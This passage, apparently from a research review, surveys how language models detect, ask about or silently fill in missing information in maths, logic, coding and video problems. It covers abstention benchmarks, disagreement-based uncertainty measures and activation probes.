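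The two tests gave very different results for math problems written as equations. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose the right question 96.7% of the time, but its F1 for detection was only 22. Answering "not sure" at random would score about 43. GPT-4o scored 30 on detection and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's detection score rose to 84 and Claude's to 97, but Gemini's fell to 12. A model can therefore be good at identifying a missing fact from a list of questions, yet rarely report that one is missing when it can give an answer instead.

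Overconfidence was most extreme on the planning problems. About 42% of them were underspecified, but GPT-4o answered "not sure" on only 0.7%. Across models and problems, detecting that a fact was missing correlated only weakly with identifying which fact it was (about 0.1 in logic and planning, and just under 0.3 in mathematics).

### Asking without a list

In ordinary use, a model has to decide for itself whether to ask for information it lacks. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Plus, Claude 3.7, o3-mini and Grok 3 mini. It used 1,311 incomplete problems made from competition mathematics, some missing a fact and others missing the question.

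When the prompt contained only the problem, about 25% of the models' responses included a request for information. When the prompt also invited questions, the rate rose to about 50%. DeepSeek-R1's rate, for example, rose from 21% to 49% on the easier problems with a missing fact, and Grok 3 mini's from 34% to 56%. Even with the invitation, each model produced questions on at most about 8% of the complete problems, so the increase wasn't just a general rise in questions.

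The invitation also changed how long DeepSeek-R1 reasoned before asking about a missing fact. On the easier problems without the invitation, traces that led to such a question were 2.35 times as long as its usual traces on complete problems. With the invitation, they were 0.61 times as long. It seems the model could often find the gap quickly but kept working unless the prompt made asking an acceptable way to finish. Ouyang's examples in *TREECUT* had a similar effect on o3-mini.

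Even when given permission to report gaps, models left about half of them unreported. A good question is useful only if the model uses the reply properly. Kamiński and colleagues found that using the reply was the larger obstacle once a probe was deciding when to ask.

### When answering is reasonable

All these tests count some answers to incomplete questions as errors, but people often answer such questions. Suppose someone asks what a food budget of £50 a week comes to per month. The length of the month is missing, but answering "about £217", based on an average month, is better than asking which month they mean.

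Exams encourage pupils to answer even when a fact seems to be missing. A pupil expects every question to have an answer, so she may reasonably suspect that she has misread the question. The scoring also gives her little reason to leave a blank. If a correct answer earns one mark and anything else earns none, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 marks on average, while a blank earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost a mark, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 marks. Yang and Wang cite research suggesting that tests which score only accuracy reward models for guessing in the same way.

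The exam convention is a poor guide for someone with a practical problem. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how many 60-centimetre tiles to buy for a living room six metres long, but doesn't give the width. They argue that any specific answer based on the model's own assumptions would be meaningless. That is true of "100" with no explanation, which assumes a square room. But a model could say that the user needs ten tiles for every 60 centimetres of width, so 50 for a room three metres wide and 100 for one six metres wide. That reply is correct, makes clear that the width is missing, and may save the user another message.

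Whether a model should ask about a missing fact or assume it depends largely on how much the fact matters. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that is meant to fill routine gaps from context and ask when the reply could change the outcome. If the user doesn't respond, it is meant to proceed on sensible assumptions where appropriate but wait before consequential decisions. By this standard, the model needn't ask about the food budget but probably should ask about the tiles. The announcement gives no figures for how often the model correctly judges which gaps are routine.

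Some assumptions are unreasonable whatever the stakes. In the *TREECUT* problems, o3-mini made an assumption about restaurant prices that the text contradicted. The $9.99 handling charge in Liu and colleagues' example doesn't contradict anything, but no customer would expect a model to invent it.

Benchmarks differ in how they score answers that state an assumption. If a model replies, "Assuming that the room is square, you need 100 tiles," *AbstentionBench* could count the reply as a success because it accepts caveats. Fan and colleagues would probably count it as a failure, since they require the model to identify the missing fact and either decline to answer or ask for it. Huang and colleagues would too, because the reply contains no question. Abstention rates from different studies therefore aren't directly comparable, even for the same model.

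*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) accepts a reply that asks for clarification, gives an answer that depends on a stated assumption, or declines to answer. Six kinds of edit left facts missing or conflicting in its 274 problems. Several models did well when the edit removed a number, but worse when it cut down a condition or disturbed a qualifying phrase. No model did well on all six kinds, even though the scoring gave credit for sensible conditional answers.

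Stating an assumption also shows the user that the model detected that a fact was missing. A model that answers only "100 tiles" may have detected that the width was missing and assumed a square room, or it may not have detected the omission at all.

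## How a model settles on one answer when several fit

A model that answers "100 tiles" when the problem doesn't give the room's width has assumed one of many possible widths. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) studies such choices using puzzles whose solutions can all be listed. In 72 abstract puzzles, five entities are each assigned a different value from a set of five, and a list of exclusions leaves two, four or six solutions. Another 48 are logic puzzles about who lives in which house, with clues removed until two, three or four solutions remain.

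The prompts explicitly allowed any valid solution, so giving one was not fabrication. The experiment therefore shows which solution models choose, but doesn't test whether they would have reported that the puzzle was underdetermined.

### A default solution

Four open-weight models answered each puzzle 32 times. Hou and Tang call a model's most frequent valid solution its default.

| Puzzles | Default's share of valid answers | Expected share if the model chose evenly |
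|---|---|---|
| Abstract, two solutions | 78–88% | 57% |
| Abstract, six solutions | 58–72% | 26% |
| Houses, four solutions | 65–78% | 35% |

(The last column is higher than 1/2, 1/6 and 1/4 because one solution usually comes out ahead by luck in 32 random draws.)

Different models often had the same default. Pairs of the three main models shared a default on 63–81% of the abstract puzzles and 66–77% of the house puzzles. If one model in each pair had chosen evenly, the two would have agreed on about 30% and 39%, respectively.

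The models could still reach the other solutions. When the researchers added facts that left only one solution, average success was 95–100% on the abstract puzzles, even for solutions the models rarely gave otherwise, and 77–100% on the house puzzles. But the added facts also make a puzzle easier, so this doesn't show that a model had considered those solutions when it answered the original.

### Search order

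The order of a search can decide which answer a solver finds. In a small rota, Dan, Eve and Fay must each work a different day from Monday to Wednesday, and Eve can't work on Wednesday. Four rotas fit. A solver who takes the people in alphabetical order and gives each the first free day gets Dan on Monday, Eve on Tuesday and Fay on Wednesday. A solver who starts with Eve, because she has the fewest options, gets Eve on Monday, Dan on Tuesday and Fay on Wednesday. Both stop at the first rota that works, so neither learns that there are others.

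The models' answers looked more like the second solver's. Hou and Tang fixed both methods' predictions in advance for 48 new puzzles, each presented in four ways. Where the predictions differed, 42–48% of the three main models' answers matched the fewest-options method and 11–16% matched name order. The rest matched neither, so the fewest-options method is only a partial explanation. The result also doesn't show that models count options, because the entity with the fewest options is the one named most often in the exclusions, and a model might start with it for that reason.

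When the prompt listed the values in reverse, the share of answers matching the solution predicted for the new order rose by 42–49 percentage points. Telling the models to search the entities and values in a particular order raised the share matching that order's solution by 39–72 points.

A smaller experiment suggests that much of the choice of answer happens during solving. The researchers cut 24 written solutions per model at nine points and had the model finish the solution 16 times from each cut. The share of continuations that reached the original answer grew over much of the reasoning. It rose most sharply for Qwen3-1.7B, by 44 percentage points, around the place where the model first guessed a value, compared with 11 and 18 percentage points there for the other two models.

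### One reading of an incomplete coding task

The same problem arises in programming when a task description leaves something out. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives the example of a function that must return the maximum value in a list of integers, decimals and strings. The description doesn't define "maximum" for such a list. Models consistently returned the largest number, whether integer or decimal, but the task's tests required the largest integer.

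To test this more widely, they used versions of 378 short Python tasks with one or more requirements removed. They sampled programs from three models, ran them on the same test inputs, and treated programs with identical outputs as one reading of the task. The table shows how often all the samples had the same reading.

| Model | All 10 samples agreed | All 25 samples agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 59.5% |
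| GPT-4.1-mini | 56.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.3% | 43.4% |

On average across the altered benchmarks, which also included ambiguous and contradictory descriptions, the chance that two sampled programs gave different outputs on a test input rose by a factor of 2.79. But that average comes from the tasks where samples differed, so we can infer little from it about the many tasks where they didn't.

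Agreement is harmless when all the samples match what the user wanted, but in 32.3% of the incomplete tasks and 11.1% of the original ones, all ten of GPT-4.1-mini's samples agreed on a program that failed the tests. Such a program may satisfy the shortened description and still be useless to the user.

### Disagreement as a detector

These results matter because several methods use disagreement to detect missing information. The researcher asks a model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, groups answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely they spread. A common measure is entropy:

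H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of samples in each group. H is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if they split evenly between two.

The problem "Priya earns £12 an hour and works five days a week. How much does she earn in a week?" leaves out the hours per day, but a model might assume eight every time and answer 12 × 8 × 5 = £480. The table compares ten invented samples for this problem with samples for three others.

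| Problem | Ten answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's pay, eight hours a day stated | £480 ten times | 0 |
| Priya's pay, hours missing | £480 ten times | 0 |
| James's sprints, length missing | 450 m four times, 900 m four times, 540 m twice | 1.52 |
| A long but complete calculation | The right answer four times, three wrong ones twice each | 1.92 |

The detector gives both versions of Priya's problem the same score, although only one has a determined answer. It flags James's problem, but only at thresholds low enough that it also flags the complete calculation.

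Taking more samples helps only if the model sometimes gives another answer. If it does so 26% of the time, ten samples will still all agree about 5% of the time. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it takes about 300 samples to be equally sure of catching an answer that appears 1% of the time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that the usual estimate of entropy, which measures how much the answers vary, is too low on average at typical sample sizes. If the model always fills in a missing value the same way, such as by assuming eight hours, no number of samples will reveal that the value is missing. Asking a second model may not help either, because it may make the same assumption.

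Richter and Papadakis also simulated a system in which GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its sampled programs disagreed, and another model that knew the intended program answered. This raised the pass rate on the incomplete tasks from 32.7% to 51.3%, still well short of the 75.8% for the original descriptions. The system never asked about a gap that all the sampled programs had filled in the same way. When it did ask, the question could be about a minor difference between the programs and leave the main misunderstanding in place.

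Shuffling the prompt might reveal some alternative solutions. Hou and Tang found that asking models to choose a solution at random barely changed the variety of their answers to the abstract puzzles, but relabelling the values and shuffling the facts had a much larger effect. On the six-solution puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B went from the equivalent of about 2.5 equally common solutions to 4.6. A puzzle with a single solution would still have only one after shuffling, so new valid answers would be good evidence that the puzzle was underdetermined. But Priya's problem has little to shuffle, and the model would probably still assume an eight-hour day after any rearrangement.

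### Spread from difficulty

How well the spread of a model's answers reveals an underdetermined problem depends partly on which inputs are compared. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,000 damaged inputs, each paired with its undamaged version, and on a separate set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions. The total spread of answers separated damaged inputs from undamaged ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.73–0.78 across three model set-ups. On the unmatched questions, the AUROC was 0.49–0.50, no better than chance. One likely reason is that the two inputs in a matched pair share most sources of difficulty, while unrelated questions differ in how hard they are as well as in how clear they are.

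Their remedy is to generate possible clarifications of the question, answer each one, and divide the spread into three parts. The first is the spread that remains after clarification, the second is the spread between clarifications, and the third is disagreement between different versions of the model, which reflects gaps in what it has learned. A single fixed model has no third part, which leaves the formula that earlier methods used:

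total spread = average spread after clarification + spread between clarifications

Suppose half of a model's answers to James's problem assume 50-metre sprints and half assume 100-metre ones. The total spread is 1. Once we state the length, all the answers agree, so the first term is 0 and the second is 1. The long calculation's question was already complete, so clarifying it changes nothing and all of its spread stays in the first term. In tests of the full three-part method, using only the second term, the spread between clarifications, raised the AUROC to 0.77–0.79 on the matched pairs and 0.60–0.67 on the others.

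The clarifications must vary the missing fact, however, so the model generating them must first identify that fact. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that the answers are then often unnecessary, because the number and likelihood of the different readings already measure the ambiguity. Their method uses only the readings and achieved an average AUROC of 0.63 on three ambiguity benchmarks, against 0.61 for methods that compare answers, but both figures are too low for a dependable detector.

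Hard problems don't always produce a spread of answers, either. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of competition mathematics problems, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. This shows that a model can repeat an answer without good grounds for it, but the problems had definite answers, so the result doesn't show how reasoning affects spread when a fact is missing.

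### Regression with too few examples

Choosing a default resembles regularization, which uses a stated preference to pick one of many solutions. Researchers have studied this by training small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on linear regression.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch only on numbers. Each prompt contained example lists of 20 numbers, each paired with an output. The output was a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, using hidden weights that stayed the same within a prompt but changed between prompts. The transformer had to predict the output for a new list. With fewer than 20 examples, many sets of weights fit the examples.

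The £10 bill from earlier is a version with two weights and one example, the input (1, 1) with output 10. Its minimum-norm solution, (5, 5), predicts 5 for the input (1, 0) and 20 for (2, 2). Every solution predicts 20 for (2, 2), but the prediction for (1, 0) depends on the preference for the minimum norm.

Garg and colleagues measured how the transformer's prediction changed as they varied the new input, to find which weights it was effectively using. The direction of those weights matched the minimum-norm solution almost perfectly, no matter how few examples the prompt contained.

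Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, found the same with inputs of eight numbers and suggested a reason. The hidden weights in training came from a bell curve centred on zero, so the minimum-norm solution gives the smallest expected squared error. When they added noise to the outputs, the predictions followed ridge regression, with the Bayes-optimal penalty on large weights for that amount of noise. In tests without noise, transformers with eight or more layers matched the minimum-norm solution, while those with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression.

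A language model might similarly assume an eight-hour day because eight-hour days are common in its training text. But a fixed preference among solutions can't explain the puzzle results, because reversing the list of values changes the model's default answer even though the solutions stay the same.

The training goals also differ. Squared error is minimized by predicting the average of the possibilities, as *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) derives for linear regression. The average of two rotas isn't a rota, so a language model has to pick one, though in principle its probabilities could still cover all four rotas. Transformers can learn to represent a range of solutions when they are trained to do so. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, describes some trained to infer a probability distribution over a statistical model's unknowns.

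Neither kind of experiment shows that a model represents the solutions it doesn't choose. Akyürek and colleagues trained probes that recovered the minimum-norm weights from the later layers, but those are the weights of the chosen solution. A transformer could compute them without recording that others fit, just as the rota solver can stop at the first success. Richter and Papadakis likewise say their results can't distinguish a model that never represents the other readings from one that considers them without expressing them.

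Token probabilities offer some evidence that one model computed more than one answer, though not that it detected the ambiguity. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI models number sequences with more than one valid continuation under the rules listed in the prompt. For example, 7, 11, 15 could continue with 19 or with another 15. The older model text-davinci-003 chose only one continuation, but it almost always gave the correct alternatives a higher probability than any wrong number. When the task was to choose the rule instead of the next number, the correct alternatives ranked above the wrong options at most 30% of the time.

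## Reading missing information from activations, before and during the solution

Sampling answers can't reveal that a problem is missing information if the model always fills it in the same way, so researchers have also looked for signs of missing information in the model's activations, before it writes anything and while it reasons.

### Running a probing experiment

Kamiński and colleagues followed a fairly typical procedure:

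1. Collect equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, in matched pairs where possible. They used about 600 from each dataset.
2. Run the model once over each prompt, without letting it reply, and save the activation at the last token for every layer.
3. Set aside a fifth of the questions. Train a probe on the rest, with a penalty on large weights like the one in ridge regression.
4. Score the probe on the questions set aside. Repeat until each fifth has had its turn, and average the scores.
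5. Compare the layers and choose one.
6. Shuffle the labels at random and run the experiment again.

The choice of token determines what the experiment can show about timing. It also affects which cues a probe can use. Chat prompts normally end with the same marker, so any difference in the last token's activation must come from the earlier text. Tokens in a reasoning trace differ from problem to problem, so a probe there can also pick up on the words themselves.

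The probe must be tested on new problems because it could fit the training problems whatever their labels. With three points on a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate any one from the other two, unless all three lie on one line. Similarly, when each activation contains thousands of numbers, a probe can easily separate 480 training questions by label, even if the labels are random.

With shuffled labels, the AUROC on held-out questions should be about 0.5. A higher score would suggest that information about the held-out labels had leaked into the training or the choice of layer. Kamiński and colleagues got 0.47 to 0.52. This check doesn't catch a probe that relies on wording, such as one that only detects the word "some", because shuffling also breaks the connection between wording and labels.

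### Reading questions that a model answered anyway

This line of research goes back to *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). Its questions came with passages, some of which didn't contain the answer. Each probe was trained on only 800 examples, using final-layer activations from the start of the model's reply. The table gives results for Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, as F1 scores (0 to 100) for identifying unanswerable questions. The hint told the model what to do if a question had no answer.

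| Dataset | Model's replies | Replies with the hint | Probe on the first layer | Probe on the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 46 | 92 | 39 | 90 |
| Natural Questions | 14 | 84 | 42 | 87 |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 67 | 15 | 78 |

The first layer serves as a baseline because its vectors don't yet reflect the surrounding text. Without the hint, the model tried to answer nearly all of the unanswerable MuSiQue questions, so the last-layer probe must have identified many that the model went on to answer. In a plot of the activations, the unanswerable questions that the model tried to answer lay between the answerable ones and those it correctly rejected.

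Slobodkin and colleagues then tested whether Flan-UL2 used this information. At the first step of each reply to a SQuAD question, they made the smallest change to the activation that would stop any linear probe from recovering the label. The model's F1 fell from 50 to 31. Its exact-match score on answerable questions fell less, from 87% to 82%, so the change did some wider damage but mainly affected the model's ability to reject unanswerable questions.

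The activation's timing is slightly uncertain, because the paper describes it both as belonging to the first generated token and as coming before the model starts its answer. If the first description is literal, the model may already have written one token, which could be the start of "unanswerable".

### At the end of the prompt

Kamiński and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by not having the models generate any text. They tested six open models from four developers, with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC, averaged over four datasets, ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across models.

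These averages include an easy dataset, made up partly of questions that nobody can answer. The probes scored about 0.995 on it, but wording alone is enough to tell most of its answerable and unanswerable questions apart. If the average over all four datasets is 0.94, the average over the other three is about 0.92, which is still high. Two of those three consist of mathematics problems with information missing from the question.

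One of their worked examples shows how individual readings can be wrong. A user wants to know how much she will raise by selling muffins and reveals one fact per message. Before each reply from Qwen3.5-9B, a probe trained on similar conversations estimates the probability that necessary information is still missing.

| Latest fact | Needed facts still missing | Probe's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six trays | Muffins per tray, price, donation | 0.995 |
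| Twelve muffins per tray | Price, donation | 0.793 |
| "The muffins I do sell" cost $2 each | Donation | 0.345 |
| She donates a quarter first | None | 0.403 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe misses the gap in the third row, and the model answers too early, multiplying 72 muffins by $2 to get $144. After the fourth message, the model gives the right answer, $108, but the probe's estimate rises slightly even though nothing is missing anymore. The third row is hard because only the phrase "the muffins I do sell" suggests that some muffins aren't sold. A reader who assumed that the text mentioned everything relevant would also get $144.

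Later estimates in a conversation can also reflect the model's earlier replies, so only the first is taken before the model has written anything. This doesn't affect the AUROC scores for single questions.

### Along the reasoning trace

Xiros and colleagues sampled 20 evenly spaced tokens from each piece of generated text. In three reasoning models, their first probe distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems better than chance in the earliest part of the trace. Its AUROC then stayed roughly flat and declined slightly in the final reply. The AUROC of the second probe, which predicted whether the model would treat the problem as unsolvable, started lower, rose steadily, overtook the first probe's, and peaked in the final reply.

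Part of that rise comes from how the labels were made. A judging model read the generated text to decide whether the solver had treated the problem as unsolvable. The text often states the solver's verdict towards the end, so a probe there reads activations that reflect those words. The low starting value is more informative, because it suggests that the solver's eventual verdict is harder to read at first than whether the problem has a solution.

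Liu and colleagues appear to contradict the flat curve. They tested five reasoning models and found that a probe's accuracy at separating answerable from unanswerable questions rose steadily through the trace, ending above 0.8 in most models. They write of an answerability signal "during reasoning", which could suggest that it develops as the model works. The three experiments differ in several ways that affect the comparison:

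| | Kamiński and colleagues | Xiros and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | The last one in the prompt | 20 from the generated text | All those generated so far |
| How they combine tokens | Only one token | Score each separately | Average the probe's outputs |
| Activation | Hidden state at a layer that did well across datasets | Hidden state at layer 16, 18 or 36 | Attention output at layers 17 to 30, before it joins the hidden state |
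| Problems | Six datasets, half of each unanswerable | ReliableMath, with missing and contradictory facts, mostly unsolvable | SUM, with five kinds of defect, half unanswerable |
| Measure over time | None | AUROC | Accuracy with a cut-off of 0.5 |

Averaging a probe's outputs over more tokens can raise accuracy even when the information at each token stays the same. Suppose the outputs average 0.55 for unanswerable questions and 0.45 for answerable ones, with bell-curve noise of standard deviation 0.2. The output at a single token falls on the correct side of 0.5 about 60% of the time. If we average the outputs at 16 independent tokens, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.2/√16 = 0.05, and the average falls on the correct side about 84% of the time. Tokens in a trace aren't independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but accuracy would still rise.

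The fixed cut-off could have a similar effect. Early in the trace, a probe might rank the questions well but give nearly all of them scores below 0.5. If the scores later spread out around 0.5, accuracy will improve even if the ranking doesn't. Liu and colleagues trained their probes on tokens from the whole trace, so a cut-off that suits the typical token may not suit the first few.

The best evidence on this question comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which both groups tested. In addition to the accuracy curve, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC for the complete trace. Kamiński and colleagues tried to reproduce that result, but read the activation at the end of the prompt. The second dataset, UMWP, contains school word problems.

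| Where the probe reads | SUM | UMWP |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.871 | 0.948 |
| Complete reasoning trace | 0.912 | 0.926 |

For this model, a probe at the end of the prompt does almost as well on SUM as one that averages over the whole trace, and slightly better on UMWP. So most of the information a linear probe can read from the finished reasoning seems to be available before the model starts writing. The rising accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that the information first appears during reasoning.

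The comparison isn't controlled. Kamiński and colleagues trained a separate probe on each dataset, while Liu and colleagues trained theirs on SUM and applied it to UMWP. Liu and colleagues also told the model to say "I don't know" if information was missing. Differences of a few hundredths could easily come from these choices. The trace did help on SUM, whose competition problems may need more steps than one forward pass allows, but neither group measured how far the missing fact was from the target.

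### Weaknesses in the early readings

In the traces that Fan and colleagues studied, written doubts began so early that the model could already have written that a number was missing within the first tenth of a trace. The flat curve that Xiros and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a signal that precedes the trace's first token, but only a reading from the end of the prompt can confirm it.

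Their prompts may also have helped the solvability probe. They pooled replies to several prompts. One prompt, which they used only with unsolvable problems, told the model that the problem was very likely unsolvable because of a contradiction or missing information. If they included replies to this prompt in the pool, as their description suggests, the probe could have used the prompt as a cue at any point in the trace. Unsolvable problems made up 81% of the probe's data, compared with 78% of the original dataset, which also suggests that they included those replies.

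If a quarter of the unsolvable cases came with this prompt, and the probe detected it every time but otherwise performed at chance, its AUROC would be 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. The seven models' solvability probes scored between 0.655 and 0.872, so the cue couldn't account for the strongest results, but it could account for most of the lowest score's margin over chance. Repeating the analysis without that prompt would show how much it mattered.

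These scores are also lower than those of Kamiński and colleagues. One likely reason is that many defects in *ReliableMath* take step-by-step reasoning to spot. Another is that the probe scored each token separately, and many tokens in a trace deal with local details of the algebra.

### Interrupting the solution

A more direct way to find out what a model can report partway through a solution is to stop it and ask. Liu and colleagues did this on SUM, using replies that invented an answer and replies that reached the 10,000-token limit without finishing. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the weaker models, invented answers made up 28% of the replies to the test set's unanswerable questions, and unfinished replies made up 55%.

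The unfinished replies were stopped wherever the model had written "wait", and the replies that had ended in an invented answer were stopped at each blank line. At every stop, the model had to give a final answer immediately. In more than half of the unfinished replies, it could correctly answer "I don't know". It also did so in a notable share of the replies that had ended in an invented answer, and this share was higher for larger models.

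This is good evidence that the models could have abstained earlier, though a model may have abstained at only a few of the many stops in a long trace. The models abstained less often across the stops in replies that eventually failed than in those that succeeded, and they gave "I don't know" with less confidence in the failed replies.

At each stop, Liu and colleagues also asked the model to explain why the question was unanswerable. The models gave correct explanations for a high proportion of the questions they had failed. But the request included the fact that the question had no answer, so it tested whether a model can find a flaw once told there is one, as the multiple-choice format of *QuestBench* does. Asking neutrally whether the question was answerable, and why, would also have tested whether the model can detect that there is a flaw.

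The probe often flagged a question before the model would abstain. Liu and colleagues prompted the models for an immediate answer when the probe's average passed its threshold. On SUM, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered "I don't know" 24.5% of the time and Qwen3-8B did so 48.3% of the time. Some of the other cases may have been false alarms, but these abstention rates are low given how well the probe separates the two kinds of question. Interventions on the activations could test whether a stronger signal would change the models' behavior.

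### Which quantities matter, and which depend on which

A probe for answerability can show whether a model judges a problem answerable, but not how it reached that judgment. Someone working backwards through a word problem needs to know which quantities the answer depends on and whether the text supplies them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of information in a much smaller model.

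Researchers trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch on synthetic school math problems, such as counting the backpacks in a school with several kinds of classroom. The sentences in each problem were in random order, and some described quantities that weren't needed to answer the question. The worked solutions used in training included only the necessary steps. The model solved 99% of new problems of the same kind and almost never calculated anything unnecessary, which required it to identify the relevant quantities before calculating them.

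Ye and colleagues tested this with a modified probe. They cut the text off at the end of the problem, appended the name of one quantity between two marker tokens, and read the final layer at the second marker. For problems with 15 operations, the longest in that training set, the probe was 99.8% accurate at predicting whether the answer depended on that quantity. For problems with 23 operations, it was 94.7% accurate.

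A similar probe could predict whether one quantity depended on another when the names of both were appended to the input. It was about 99% accurate even for quantities that weren't needed to answer the question. When the question came last, the probe worked before the model had processed it.

These readings differ slightly from a reading at the last prompt token, because the model processes the appended names too and can do some of the computation there. Training also slightly changed how the model represented its input. Ye and colleagues got much lower scores when they repeated the procedure on a model with random weights, so this change alone can't explain the results.

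In the school trip problem, probes like these would show that the cost depends on the coach hire, the ticket bill and the numbers of pupils and guides, but not that the text never gives the number of guides. The list of needed quantities would be the same if the text did give it, so the list alone can't separate solvable problems from underdetermined ones. A sufficiency check must also compare the list with the facts given.

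Ye and colleagues came close to testing that as well. A third probe, applied as the solution began and after each step, identified which quantities the model could calculate next. At the start, these are the quantities whose values the text states outright. A missing fact would then appear as a needed quantity that depends on no others but still can't be calculated. But every problem in their training and test data was complete, so no such quantity occurred. The model may have had all the information needed to detect a missing fact, but its training never required it to combine that information.

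This small model was trained on only one kind of problem, so it may not work the same way as a large model trained on ordinary text. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made mistakes such as calculating unnecessary quantities, but they couldn't read those models' activations. A useful follow-up would run the three probes on a large open model and then delete a needed fact from the problem. If the model combines the information these probes read to judge whether a problem is underdetermined, its mistakes about which quantities are needed should predict which missing facts it fails to detect.

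### Physical scenes with no visible outcome

Missing information can also be visual. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses a physics simulator to make pairs of videos, one showing the outcome and one not. In 202 pairs, a wall hides the crucial event. Another 500 pairs show chaotic systems, such as tumbling dice or a ball falling through rows of pegs, and one video in each pair stops before the result.

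The chaotic scenes resemble the nearly parallel equations whose solution jumped when one total changed by 0.0001. The laws of physics determine where the ball lands, but a difference in its starting position too small to see in the video could change where it lands. The other 702 pairs use the complete videos and alter the question, for example by asking about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear. *TRAPSBench* uses the term "ill-posed" only for these altered questions.

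The researchers tested 16 models that accept images and text. For four of them, the table shows the percentage of unanswerable videos on which the model abstained, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a prompt that included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Hidden outcome, ordinary prompt | Hidden outcome, told to abstain | Chaotic scene, ordinary prompt | Chaotic scene, told to abstain |
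|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 76% | 43% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19% | 84% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 11% | 83% | 12% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11% | 11% | 0.2% | 8% |

Newer models may do better. The models tested here generally abstained more often when the question was altered than when visual evidence was missing. Qwen3-VL Instruct, a larger relative of the last model in the table, rejected 82% of the altered questions about chaotic scenes with the ordinary prompt, but abstained on only 12% of the chaotic videos. Many of the altered questions contain a mistake that a reader could detect without watching the video.

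Pramono and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, which rarely abstained with either prompt. A probe trained on videos with hidden outcomes separated the chaotic pairs with an AUROC of 0.757, and one trained on chaotic scenes scored 0.882 on hidden outcomes. The scores barely changed (0.756 and 0.866) when the researchers kept only the unanswerable videos on which the model had given a definite answer, along with their matched partners. As with the reading questions of 2023, the activations contained information about whether a question was answerable that did not show in the model's replies.

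The scores are somewhat too high, because the researchers tried 37 layers and reported whichever did best on the test data. The probe might also detect only that the outcome is out of sight, since the answerable video in each of these pairs shows the outcome, while the unanswerable one hides it behind a wall or ends too early. An outcome can be out of sight and still be determined. For example, we can predict where a ball rolling down a straight track will go even if the video stops early. Testing the probe on videos of predictable events, cut short in the same way, would show whether it detects undetermined outcomes or just unseen ones.

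The probe trained on hidden outcomes scored 0.913 on the altered questions about chaotic scenes, where both members of a pair use the same complete video. This result is harder to explain by the shortcut, because the probe's training pairs had the same question and differed only in the wall, so it couldn't have learned to recognise odd questions from their wording. It must have picked up something that a blocked view and a question about a nonexistent ball have in common. The reverse pairing of topics gave much weaker results in some cases, as low as 0.573 between the two sets of altered questions, so this common feature doesn't extend equally to every kind of missing information.

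## Whether the signal is specific to missing information

A probe can separate solvable from underdetermined problems without responding to missing information as such. The underdetermined problems may be harder or more oddly worded, or the model may be about to refuse for some other reason. If models have a distinct internal state for missing information, a probe that reads it should pass these tests:

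| Test | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| It works on new wordings, subjects and languages | The probe learned a quirk of one dataset |
| It beats a classifier that sees only word counts | The probe reads vocabulary |
| It stays low for contradictory problems | The probe detects any defect |
| It stays low for hard but solvable problems | The probe predicts failure |
| It stays low when the model merely doesn't know a fact | The probe detects ignorance |
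| It stays low for solvable problems in odd wording | The probe detects unusual text |

The first test, whether a probe transfers between datasets, is not conclusive. A probe may transfer without detecting missing facts because both datasets share a shortcut, such as shorter texts for the unsolvable problems. It may also fail to transfer because it learned a shortcut specific to one dataset, even if the model represents missing information the same way on both.

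### From one dataset to another

For every pairing of six datasets, Kamiński and colleagues trained a probe on one and applied it unchanged to the other. SUM and UMWP cover mathematics, and SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue cover reading. SelfAware and KUQ mix questions that nobody can answer with ordinary factual ones.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC across six models |
|---|---|---|
| One mathematics set | The other mathematics set | 0.77–0.97 |
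| One reading set | The other reading set | 0.77–0.90 |
| Mathematics or SQuAD | The other of the two | 0.66–0.94 or 0.38–0.94, depending on the layer |
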